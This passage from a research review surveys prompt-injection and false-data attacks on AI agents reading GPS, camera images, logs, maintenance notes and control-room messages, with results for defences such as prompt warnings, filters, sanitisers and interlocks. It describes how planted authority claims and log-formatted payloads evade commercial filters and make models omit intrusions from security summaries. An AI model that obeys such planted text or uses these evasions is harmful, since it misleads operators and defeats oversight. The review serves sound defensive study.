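Many of the affected ships and aircraft are probably not the intended targets. An advisory from the Republic of the Marshall Islands (2025), where many merchant ships are registered, states that spoofing made over 117 vessels appear to be at Beirut's airport on 4 April 2024. It names Israeli air bases as sources of widespread spoofing that affects both ships and civilian aircraft. It also cites the European Union's aviation safety agency, which often links interference in the region to defence against drones and missiles. In March 2025,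 the UN agencies responsible for shipping, aviation and telecommunications issued a joint appeal to protect satellite navigation, reproduced in Marine Link's *UN Agencies Call for Protection of Satellite Navigation* (2025).

GPS interference near Los Angeles on the night of 29 January 2026 left unusually good independent evidence. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reports that seven ships approaching Long Beach told the traffic service that their GPS had failed. AIS broadcasts from at least seven vessels showed sudden jumps in position, and one container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. Aircraft over nearby islands transmitted signs of the same problem. Fixed government receivers on land that monitor satellite signals also recorded anomalies within the same hour.

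The land stations help rule out a fault on board any one ship. Software could reject the impossible speed without a second sensor. It is less clear whether the ships experienced jamming or spoofing, since the crews reported outages while the ships broadcast false positions. Haley and Goward consider the jumps consistent with spoofing, but a receiver with a weak signal can also give wrong positions.

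There was probably no attacker. The US Coast Guard identified a GPS test as the likely cause, and Haley and Goward agree, though they note that the data are inconclusive. All the affected ships reached port safely in clear weather. The Coast Guard publishes a schedule of such tests, but many crews may not have known about this one. An agent on a ship could read the schedule to help it interpret a strange position, but the schedule wouldn't provide the correct position.

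### Accidents blamed on spoofing

Showing that a false position caused an accident is harder than showing that a ship received one. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025. The day before, a British maritime security office had reported several hours of GPS interference in the area. The tracking company Pole Star Global compared the ship's broadcast positions with a satellite image in an analysis published by the shipping news site gCaptain. Most of the positions were within one small area, but others were farther south, where Pole Star thinks the ship never went.

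Pole Star and another maritime data company, Windward, blamed spoofing for the grounding. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* treats their analyses as independent, but notes that the ship's operator had not confirmed the cause. The evidence for false positions is fairly strong, but to show that those positions caused the grounding, an investigator would also need to know what the crew saw on the electronic chart, whether they believed it, and what the radar showed.

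A small position error can be more dangerous than a large one. According to Inside GNSS, Windward found that some false positions in the region jumped by as much as 6,300 kilometres, though gCaptain gives that figure as the average. A crew would notice a jump of that size but could easily miss an error of a few hundred metres, which would be much more dangerous near a reef.

A collision in June 2025 shows that interference in the area doesn't establish the cause of an accident. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* reports that the tanker Front Eagle appeared to be in Iran before it hit another tanker, the Adalynn. Windward counted about 1,000 vessels affected by interference in the region between 12 and 15 June. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reports that the owner of Front Eagle and the Joint Maritime Information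 Center, which advises ships on security, blamed a navigational error, and that the incident was officially "not security related". Interference might have contributed to such an error, but nobody has established whether it did.

The evidence is even weaker for the Meghna Princess, a cargo ship that struck a rock near the Russian port of Ust-Luga in December 2024. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Sent Bangladeshi Bulker Aground in Baltic* (2025) repeats Bangladeshi media's explanation that jamming sent the ship off course, but the ship's recorded track includes positions on land, which suggests spoofing instead.

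### Faults and gaps in the data with no attacker

Equipment faults and poor records can mislead a crew as effectively as spoofing, and official investigators have examined several cases in detail. The passenger and cargo ship Marco Polo ran aground off southern Sweden in October 2023. *Utredningen om Marco Polos grundstötning klar* (2025), a statement by Sweden's accident investigation authority (SHK), traces the accident to a fault in the ship's GPS receiver, which put the wrong position on the digital chart. The ship was on autopilot, with an officer and a lookout on the bridge, according to the Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025). Fog and rain increased during the night, which would have made it harder to check the chart by eye.

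The crew of the Rosco Poplar, which nearly ran aground in Australia's Great Barrier Reef, had several ways to discover a similar fault. The bridge display showed another ship's radar echo together with its GPS position, and the two began to separate at about 2:35 in the morning. The Maritime Executive's *Overreliance on GPS Nearly Caused Grounding in Great Barrier Reef* explains that this was a sign of a false position. At about 2:56 the Rosco Poplar entered the red zone of a navigation light, which warns ships that they are off the safe route. The pilot noticed the problem about 15 minutes later, more than half an hour after the first sign.

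A grounding alert also appeared on the traffic service's display ashore, but the operator judged it to be an error and did not tell the ship in time, according to *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* from the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator. Independent evidence is useful only if someone compares it with the main reading and takes the difference seriously.

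Investigators ruled out spoofing because nobody else nearby had reported a disturbance. That is good evidence against area-wide interference, but much weaker evidence against an attack on one receiver, like the one in the yacht trial, which might look the same as a fault. They also couldn't determine exactly what had failed, because the owner had replaced the GPS unit within days.

The problem was in the chart data itself when the cargo ship Meshka ran aground between Sweden and Denmark in May 2025. SHK (2026) found that the ship's electronic chart system lacked detailed charts of the strait. The depth information was too coarse and navigation marks were missing, so the crew had planned a route straight across a shoal. As the ship approached the shoal, the master saw marks through the window that were not on the chart. The system raised a depth alarm, but somebody on the bridge acknowledged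 it without acting. The traffic service called only when the ship was already in shallow water.

Poor voyage planning was the main cause, and SHK does not list satellite interference among the contributing factors. Without that investigation, it would have been easy to blame spoofing, since the ship was heading to a Russian port in the Baltic, where interference is common. An agent planning a route from the same charts could have made the same mistake by failing to recognise that an area without marked hazards may simply lack detailed data.

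### Why silence about agents is weak evidence

None of these incidents was an injection attack on a deployed AI agent through physical-world data. A lack of public reports would not show that no such attack had happened, partly because agents that work on physical equipment are so new that there have been few opportunities.

Poor records could also hide an attack. To recognise one, an investigator would need to know what the agent read, where the data came from and what the agent did next. The ATSB could reconstruct the Rosco Poplar's approach to the reef because the ship's voyage data recorder had saved images of the radar display. Many companies, including the utilities discussed earlier, may not keep comparable records for their agents. If a plant keeps only the final work order, investigators may be unable to tell whether it resulted from an injected note or an ordinary misdiagnosis.

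A company also might not tell anyone about an attack. The FBI and its partners encourage victims of the controller attacks to report them, but mention mandatory reports only for some organisations that answer to the Department of Energy. A supervisor who corrects an agent's strange recommendation may not think of it as a security incident. Even an attack that leaves plenty of evidence can go unrecognised for years, as the early version of Stuxnet did after 2007.

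### Injections counted on web pages

On the web, researchers can inspect the data that agents read and count the injections in it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They grouped similar matches and reviewed them, partly by hand, to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million addresses searched.

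Most of the injections came from the websites' own operators:

| Who added the text | Injections | Pages | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Businesses and others with content on the site, such as job adverts | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 | 127 | 81 |

One operator can add the same text to thousands of pages, so the number of websites is a better measure of how many operators do this. More than half of their injections were in page metadata that browsers don't display.

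Searches of two other services raised the total to 15,387 injections. The largest group was designed to make models produce useless output, while thousands of others were designed to protect content from automated copying or to identify AI visitors. Only 13 were designed to extract confidential information. An equivalent on an industrial site might be a landowner's sign meant to keep delivery robots away. The landowner would have every right to put it up, but it could still interfere with an agent's work.

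Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked, using 13 models in 5,200 trials. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its original structure, which helps a model distinguish the main content from the rest. These rates are far below the 90% that Pasquini and colleagues achieved with false explanations in telemetry. Most of the web injections were crude and repetitive, and 54 templates made up 95% of them, whereas Pasquini's group designed its attack for a particular kind of agent. The number of injections is therefore a poor measure of how many agents they have misled.

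A similar survey of physical-world data would be much harder. Anyone can download a large sample of the web or, with a suitable receiver, collect ships' broadcasts, but companies keep their equipment logs, camera images and maintenance notes private. The search method would also miss much of what matters in a plant, because it can find text that orders a model to abandon its task but not a plausible false diagnosis or a wrong pressure reading. No such search would have detected Stuxnet's recording, because it consisted entirely of genuine measurements.

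## Tests of defences carried over from text injection

Most defences for language-model agents come from work on emails, web pages and office documents, where the usual threat is a planted instruction. They try to find the instruction, get the model to ignore it, or limit the damage if the model follows it. Researchers have tried several of these defences on camera images, logs and control-room messages. Most tests measure how many attacks a defence stops. Fewer measure how much useful work it blocks, and hardly any include false data that contains no instruction.

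### A warning, a second model call and covered text

Samarakoon and colleagues repeated their sorting-table tests to try three defences. The simplest added a sentence or two to the prompt, warning that the workspace might contain printed text and telling the model to ignore any instructions in it. The second was another call to the same model, which received the photograph, the command and the proposed plan, and could correct a plan that didn't follow the command. The third was a program that found text in the photograph and covered it with a plain colour before the model received it.

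Each defence faced all 20 notes, in 1,800 trials per model. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No defence | Warning | Second call | Text covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The warning stopped nearly all the attacks on Gemini, but about 120 still succeeded on GPT-4o. Two notes accounted for half of these because they still worked every time with the command that explained the sorting rule. One forbade using the correct basket. The other described that basket as out of use, which is false evidence rather than an instruction, so it could have misled GPT-4o even if the model had followed the warning and ignored every instruction in the scene.

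The second call sometimes failed because the checking model received the same photograph, and the note in it misled that model too. On Gemini, most of the attacks that got through gave a safety or calibration reason for avoiding the correct basket, while on GPT-4o most claimed authority. Xia's grid gate failed for a similar reason when it relied on the same false telemetry as the agent. A second call also takes extra time and money for every plan, and on Gemini it was less effective than the warning.

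None of the defences made the models worse at sorting when the note was only a friendly greeting, but sorting plastic fruit doesn't require reading. Samarakoon and colleagues accept that their defences may impair robots that have to read shelf labels, packaging or medicine labels, and they did not measure this effect. The impairment could be severe for an inspection robot, since covering all the text on a gauge would hide the numbers and the unit. A warning could be more precise and tell the model to use text as information without following instructions in it, but the note about the basket shows why that wouldn't be enough.

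The notes were the same as in the undefended tests, so nobody had designed them to get past a defence. The perfect score for covered text also depends on the program finding every piece of writing, which was probably easier with a printed note on a tidy table than would be the case in a plant.

### Blurring only the suspicious text

Smart glasses can't ignore writing either, because the wearer often needs to know what a sign says. Li and colleagues, who ran the smart-glasses experiments, therefore built a filter that hides only some of it. A program finds each piece of text in the picture, and a small language model scores it from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to act as a malicious instruction. The filter blurs text that scores above 0.7.

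The filter greatly reduced most attack success rates. False reassurance about hazards fell from 61.5% to 11.5% on GPT-4o, or from about 16 photographs to three. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the three attacks that had always worked now succeeded between 11% and 16% of the time. The highest remaining rate was 23%, for false reassurance from Claude Sonnet. These are good results for a filter that requires no change to the model, but the remaining rates are too high to be safe for a blind person approaching a staircase.

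Li and colleagues argue that selectively blurring text has only a limited effect on normal use, but warn that too much blurring may remove useful information. Their results table gives only attack success rates, so it doesn't show how often the filter hid a genuine exit sign. Because the score measures whether text resembles an instruction, a sign that falsely described a blocked corridor as open might score low and stay visible.

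They also tried a defence inside the model. It compares the model's internal representations of the original and blurred pictures, and moves the parts that differ most towards the blurred version. They tested it on two models and one task, wrong exit directions. The attack success rate fell from 34.6% to 7.6% on Llama 3.2 11B and from 3.8% to zero on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The ordinary filter achieved identical reductions, so there is no evidence yet that the more complicated method adds anything. The method also uses the blurred picture as its reference, so any text the filter misses remains in that reference.

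### Filters that fail on log entries

Several companies sell filters that scan text for prompt injections before a model reads it. *LogJack* ran its 32 attack payloads past three commercial products and an open-source classifier:

| Filter | Payloads detected |
|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock guardrails | None, because the product doesn't inspect what tools return |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 1 of 32 |
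| Google Cloud Model Armor | 0 of 32 |
| ProtectAI's open-source classifier | 1 of 32, plus a false alarm on a harmless log |

Microsoft's filter caught only the most blatant attack. Yet the filters detected the same payloads when Harsh Shah, who wrote the benchmark, removed the surrounding log format. Shah's explanation is that developers train such filters on obvious attacks, and that timestamps, service names and error codes make a planted command look like routine operations. A company that tested a filter by pasting in a suspicious sentence would therefore greatly overestimate how well the filter protected an agent that reads logs.

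The sample is small, so one detection in 32 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 16%, but even that would be poor. Shah reported the problem to Google, which replied that its reward programme did not cover bypasses of its safety guardrails.

*LogJack* describes checks on the agent's outgoing commands as partly successful, because dangerous commands contain recognisable patterns, but it gives no detection rate. Such checks would work less well on a plant agent whose commands all look ordinary, because an order to stop a pump is the same text whether or not the pump should stop.

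### Marking, cleaning and fixed answers

Developers can also change how the log reaches the model or restrict its answers. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested both approaches on GPT-4o-mini, which had to classify security logs, summarise them or recommend a response. Each test included 120 logs of malicious activity, and the researchers planted text in a field that the intruder would have written. An attack succeeded if the model called the activity harmless, left it out of a summary or advised doing nothing.

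The first defence put each field between labels and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a program that removed suspicious keywords. The third used the labels and restricted the answer to a few fixed options, without removing keywords. The attacks' success rate, averaged over four types of attack and three tasks, fell from 26.6% to between 11.8% and 17.3%.

These averages make the defences look better than they were. Two of the attack types, plain orders and text disguised as encoded data, rarely or never worked even without a defence. The other two were false claims of authority and text that imitated the log's own structure. Averaging the published rates for just these two gives a different picture:

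| Defence | All four attack types | The two effective types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 50.5% |
| Labelled fields | 17.3% | 33.2% |
| Labels and keyword removal | 13.2% | 22.5% |
| Labels and fixed answers | 11.8% | 23.5% |

About a quarter of the effective attacks therefore still worked against the best defences. Adding a defence sometimes let more attacks through. With no defence, false claims of authority got 68% of malicious logs classified as harmless. Labelled fields cut this to 15%, but also making the model choose from fixed answers raised it to 33%. A fixed list stops the model from repeating the attacker's text, but a deceived model can still choose "harmless" from the list.

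Summaries were the most vulnerable. Text that imitated the log's structure succeeded in 96% of summaries without a defence and 38% with fixed answers. In the undefended summaries, the model left out the intrusion, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. It never stated the false verdict outright, so a monitor that searched for that verdict would have found none of these attacks. Products that draft shift-handover notes for plant staff could likewise omit the most important event without stating anything false.

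Pandey and Bhujang used synthetic logs and a single small model, so the percentages won't transfer directly to a plant.

### Removing everything an outsider wrote

The best result on logs came from AIOpsShield, a sanitiser built by Pasquini and colleagues that removes text written by outsiders whether or not it looks malicious. Before the agent goes into service, a program enters a harmless marker into every input it can find in the application, then searches the telemetry for it. The fields where the marker appears are the ones an outsider can write to. A language model helps produce a template for each type of record, and engineers can check the templates by hand.

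When the agent later requests telemetry, the sanitiser replaces the contents of these fields with neutral names. The same input always gets the same name, so the agent can tell that one user caused ten errors, but it can't read what the user typed. Staff can still see the original log.

The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. The sanitiser cut the success rate of the researchers' attacks from 90% to zero, and they report no effect on the agents' normal performance. Commercial and academic injection detectors had missed the same attack, which agrees with *LogJack*'s results.

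This defence is unusual because it removes false explanations, such as a claim about what caused a fault, as well as instructions, such as an order to install a program. However, it works only on text, so the attacker's faulty requests still cause real errors that the agent has to explain. An attacker could also get past it by finding an input that the engineers had missed, and it offers no protection against a compromised supplier, whose text comes from inside the system.

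The sanitiser has little effect on diagnosis as long as the agent rarely needs an outsider's text to find a fault, an assumption that suits cloud software. It probably holds for much plant software too, since the user name from a failed login is little help in diagnosing a pump. But the information in a maintenance note is in the technician's words, and replacing them with a neutral name would leave the agent knowing only that somebody had written something about the bearing. The sanitiser could still protect a plant's automatic logs while the notes went through other checks.

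### More defences, less work

Security advice often recommends several layers of defence, but layers designed separately can interfere with one another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, combined 13 text defences in 66 ways and tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as banking, travel booking and messaging. They counted both the attacks that succeeded and the ordinary tasks that the agent finished:

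| Defences | Standard attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks finished | Attacks designed for the defences that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% | No result given |
| Two (marked text, fewer tools) | 0.4% | 77.5% | 8.0% |
| Four (marking, two cleaners, action check) | 0% | 5.0% | 8.0% |

The four-layer version had a perfect security score mainly because the agent completed only two of 40 tasks. Against attacks adapted to the defences, it was no safer than the two-layer version. Comparing the versions only on attack success rate would have led to the wrong choice.

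The researchers attributed 30 of the 38 failed tasks to interactions between defences. One defence would reword text that another needed in its original form, or remove the evidence that would have justified an action. Markers added to the text could also corrupt file identifiers. Fixing these interactions raised the share of finished tasks from 5% to 35%, still less than half the undefended agent's share.

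None of these tests involved physical equipment, but industrial data contains many identifiers that must stay unchanged. If a cleaning program altered one character in a tag, the agent might request a value that doesn't exist or read the wrong pump. An engineer who adds defences to a plant agent should therefore rerun its normal jobs after adding each one.

### What training has and hasn't fixed

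Developers also train models to disregard instructions in data, which has worked very well on some channels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted nearly all the browser attacks in Anthropic's own tests, but it was much more vulnerable to attacks through skill files and still issued some dangerous commands when it read *LogJack*'s logs. A plant's owner therefore needs the attack success rate for the channel that the plant's agent will read, because a low rate for browsers is a poor guide to other channels.

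Training may also work best on attacks that developers already know. Pandey and Bhujang used earlier published research to build a simple program that imitated a language model's behaviour. The program predicted that plain orders would make 92% of malicious logs pass as harmless, but none got past the real model. The model had evidently become resistant to this well-known attack while remaining vulnerable to false claims of authority. Older results can therefore overstate the risk of one attack and miss another.

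A model that rejects injected orders can still accept false data, as GPT-5.6-luna did in the simulated household. Developers can't fix this by training models to distrust all data, because an agent that treated every pressure reading as suspect couldn't run a pump. Models would have to learn which values are implausible and what to compare them with. The Claude models in Xia's grid experiment did this well, but they had independent meters to consult.

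### Rules and an adviser in the nuclear control room

Lee and colleagues tested a set of ten optional guardrails in their simulated nuclear plant. Among other things, these required two operators to agree on high-impact actions, made operators cite a procedure, checked the signatures on incoming messages, limited how many messages one sender could send, and prevented changes to procedure documents. The researchers ran about 72 sessions in each combination of conditions. The table shows how often the plant lost a safety function:

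| Plant at the start | Safety adviser | GPT-5.4-mini, guardrails off | GPT-5.4-mini, guardrails on | Claude Haiku 4.5, guardrails off | Claude Haiku 4.5, guardrails on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Yes | 18.1% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Healthy | No | 26.4% | 20.8% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | Yes | 40.3% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | No | 23.6% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 44.4% |
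| All sessions | | 27.1% | 20.2% | 36.4% | 38.5% |

Overall, the guardrails lowered the loss rate by 6.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 2.1 points for Claude Haiku. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify a guardrail separately from the model it protects. This is sensible, but these totals are weak evidence for it. With about 287 sessions on each side of each comparison, chance could easily produce a rise of 2.1 points, and the fall of 6.9 is near the limit of what chance would explain. A safer conclusion is that the guardrails helped GPT-5.4-mini in some conditions and made no measurable difference to Claude Haiku.

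The clearest effect is in the first row, where GPT-5.4-mini's losses fell from 13 sessions to one. But the guardrails didn't always help that model either. When the plant had a leak and no adviser, its losses rose slightly. (The paper's text gives an 11.1-point fall for these conditions, but according to its own table that fall belongs to the sessions with an adviser.)

The safety adviser was no more dependable. With a healthy plant and the guardrails on, adding the adviser cut GPT-5.4-mini's losses from 20.8% to 1.4%, while Claude Haiku's rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the session records, the Claude Haiku adviser approved many requests from people falsely claiming authority, whereas the GPT-5.4-mini adviser rejected the same messages. Yet with a leak and no guardrails, GPT-5.4-mini's losses rose from 23.6% to 40.3% when the adviser was added. The adviser is much like the second call on the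 sorting table, since it runs on the same model as the operators and reads the same forged messages.

Fixed rules should be more predictable than an adviser. Lee and colleagues credit a hard-coded lock with keeping the success rate of attacks that tried to hide an alarm below 15% on both models. This is hard to confirm because the lock was one of the optional guardrails, which were off in half of the sessions. When the researchers replayed attacks of this type against two other models, the plant lost a safety function in seven of 18 sessions on Gemma and four of 18 on Qwen. Even if a lock always blocks forbidden actions, an attacker can still do harm through a series of permitted ones.

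### Why separating data from control can't correct a reading

Some researchers have stopped trying to make one model tell instructions from data and instead separate the two in software. In CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind, one model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a program. Another model, with no access to tools, extracts facts from untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks any step that isn't allowed for values from that source. An instruction planted in the text can't add a step because the model that writes the plan never receives it.

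*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the related systems FIDES and RTBAS. (This is Deep Shah, not the Shah who wrote *LogJack*.) FIDES labels each piece of data for secrecy and trustworthiness, and can hide a tool's output behind a variable so that the planner can use the output without reading it. RTBAS uses models to work out which data an action depends on. The paper reports that RTBAS prevented every targeted attack on AgentDojo and lost only a little usefulness.

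The labels also need protection. In one experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line giving a false origin defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to have the software match each result to the tool call that produced it, instead of trusting the source given in the text. If software gives a summary the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted note makes a whole day's readings untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, which in a plant could mean keeping instrument readings apart from messages from customers and suppliers.

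In the pump example, the planner could fix the plan in advance, so that the agent reads the pressure and raises the pump's speed by one step if the pressure is below 4 bar. A taped note with an instruction to close a valve then has no effect, because the plan contains no such step. But if the transmitter reports 3 bar when the true pressure is 6 bar, the software follows the plan correctly and raises the speed of a pump that was working properly.

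The agent's action is *a* = *f*(*x*), where *f* is the plan and *x* is the reading. Separation prevents the attacker from changing *f*, but an attacker who controls *x* can still cause any action that *f* can produce, and all of those actions will look authorised. The provenance label doesn't help, because it correctly identifies the transmitter as the source.

The designers could label the transmitter untrustworthy and forbid the agent from acting on it, but then the agent couldn't control the pump. Provenance can still show whether two readings share a source, so a gate can check whether a second meter is independent. Separation is therefore useful against false evidence when an independent measurement is available for comparison.

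It also works better for jobs that are easy to plan in advance, such as reading ten gauges and filling in a form. Diagnosing a fault is harder, because each result determines what to check next, and a planner that never sees the results can't choose. Developers can partly solve this by letting the untrusted side return only a number or a choice from a short list. This leaves little room for an instruction, but a technician's false report of a new bearing would still get through as one of the listed choices.

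### Read-only access, human approval and interlocks

If deception is always possible, limiting what a deceived agent can do matters more. *LogJack* recommends that a debugging agent have only the tools it needs, that a person confirm every change, and that fixed rules approve, hold or block commands according to risk. It didn't test any of these measures. Its closest test used the prompt that told models not to carry out repairs. With this prompt, no model issued a dangerous command on a harmless log, but Llama 3.3 still copied some planted commands. With read-only access, it could have written those commands but not run them.

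Read-only access works equally well against a planted order and a false reading, since the agent can act on neither, but somebody else then has to do the work. It also leaves the agent's advice unprotected. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, GPT-4o-mini had no tools, and attackers could still make it omit an intrusion from nearly every summary. An agent that can't operate any controls can still cause damage if its false summary leads a technician to replace a healthy bearing.

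Human approval is supposed to catch such mistakes, but none of the attack experiments tested it with real approvers. In Lee and colleagues' plant, a simple program acted as the supervisor. Attacks that tried to exploit the approval process ended in the loss of a safety function in 37.5% of sessions on GPT-5.4-mini and 49.2% on Claude Haiku. A person might have been more suspicious, or might have approved requests out of habit. Checking one detail may not be enough, since the cloud agent's false diagnosis included a correct version number. An approver needs to see the original data and, ideally, a measurement that the agent didn't use.

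A hard interlock is a simple device or program, separate from the agent, that stops equipment when a measurement passes a fixed limit, without relying on anyone's judgement. The chemical-plant simulator *OperAItor* has interlocks that the agent can't bypass. Its tests with equipment faults also compare several ways of checking an agent's decisions before the interlocks trip.

Without an agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended with the plant stopping, and the faults cost $399,000 under the study's assumptions. Agents based on three of the four models reduced the number of stops to between five and eight when their decisions were checked. The agent based on the fourth and smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops with no check, seven when fixed rules screened each action, and 15 when another language model judged each action instead. With only 20 scenarios, the increase from 13 to 15 could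 be due to chance. The difference between fixed rules and the judge is larger, and it fits the mixed results of second opinions on the sorting table and in the control room.

Interlocks can stop a dangerous action whether an order or a false reading caused it, if their own sensors are sound. Stuxnet's recording reached the automatic alarms as well as the operators, so an interlock needs a sensor and a controller that an attacker of the main system can't also reach. It won't prevent harm that stays within its limits, such as needless repairs or a slow loss of output. Stops are also expensive, so an attacker who only wants to halt production could do it by triggering the interlock.

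### Official advice and the evidence for it

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners lists prompt injection among the risks of AI in operational technology, but it predates most of the experiments described here. It focuses on how to connect and supervise an AI system, and much of its advice would apply to any unreliable component. The experiments support some of this advice better than the rest.

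The guidance's best-supported advice is to train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings and their own senses. Xia's independent meters provided a similar check automatically and stopped most of the unsafe power exports. These grid results suggest that a plant could also build such checks into its software.

CISA also urges owners to limit an AI system's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to make sure the plant can return to conventional automation or manual operation. There are good engineering reasons for both measures, but the evidence for them is indirect. Nobody has measured how often plant staff approve a deceived agent's proposal, and *OperAItor* tested its safety functions only against faults.

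Another recommendation is to push data out of the plant's network to the AI system, so that the AI has no standing connection back into the network. No experiment has compared this with a two-way connection. It should greatly reduce what a hijacked agent can reach, much as read-only access does, but the plant will still send the AI any false pressure readings along with the true ones.

The guidance suggests that operators ask AI systems to document clearly how they reached a decision, so that people can understand and validate the output. This could help an approver who traces the explanation back to its sources. An explanation alone is poor protection, because a model can reason clearly from a false premise. On the sorting table, GPT-4o explained that it couldn't use the correct basket because a notice marked it as out of service. The explanation accurately described why the attack had worked,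 but it would have helped only someone who asked who had written the notice.

CISA's advice to test AI systems away from production equipment is sensible. The experiments suggest that such tests should include planted text in the plant's real log formats, false readings that agree with one another, and attackers who know about the defences, and should count the ordinary jobs that the agent can still do.

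### Defences by channel

The table gives the results for each route into an agent. "Untested" means that none of the studies discussed so far gives a result. The figures for prompt wording on sensor values and manuals come from the maintenance agent that Arunkumar and colleagues attacked, and the last row comes from Xia's grid experiment.

| Defence | Sensor values | Text in camera images | Logs | Notes, manuals and messages | Operator screens |
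|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or rules in the prompt | Weak: 54% of attacks succeeded | 0% to 6.7% of attacks still succeeded | Partial | Partial: 29% of attacks succeeded | Untested |
| Second model as checker | Equipment faults only | 0% to 4.1% of attacks still succeeded | Untested | Inconsistent | Untested |
| Removing or hiding text | Not applicable | No attacks succeeded with all text covered; up to 23% with selective blurring | No attacks succeeded with the telemetry sanitiser | Untested | Untested |
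| Injection filter | No instruction to detect | Only as part of selective blurring | 0 or 1 of 32 attacks detected | Untested | Untested |
| Training the model | Untested | Resistance varies by model and task | Resistance varies by model | Resistance varies by model | Strong on web pages; industrial screens untested |
| Rules that screen actions | Failed when the gate used the same false data | Untested | Untested | Helped one model in some conditions | Risky clicks only, no attacks |
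| Separating data from control | Cannot correct a false value | Untested | Untested | Office tasks only | Untested |
| Read-only access | Untested | Untested | Model without tools still gave false summaries | Untested | Untested |
| Approval by a real person | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Hard interlocks | Equipment faults only | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
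| Independent measurement | Unsafe approvals fell from 95% to 3.1%; 20% under adaptive attack | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
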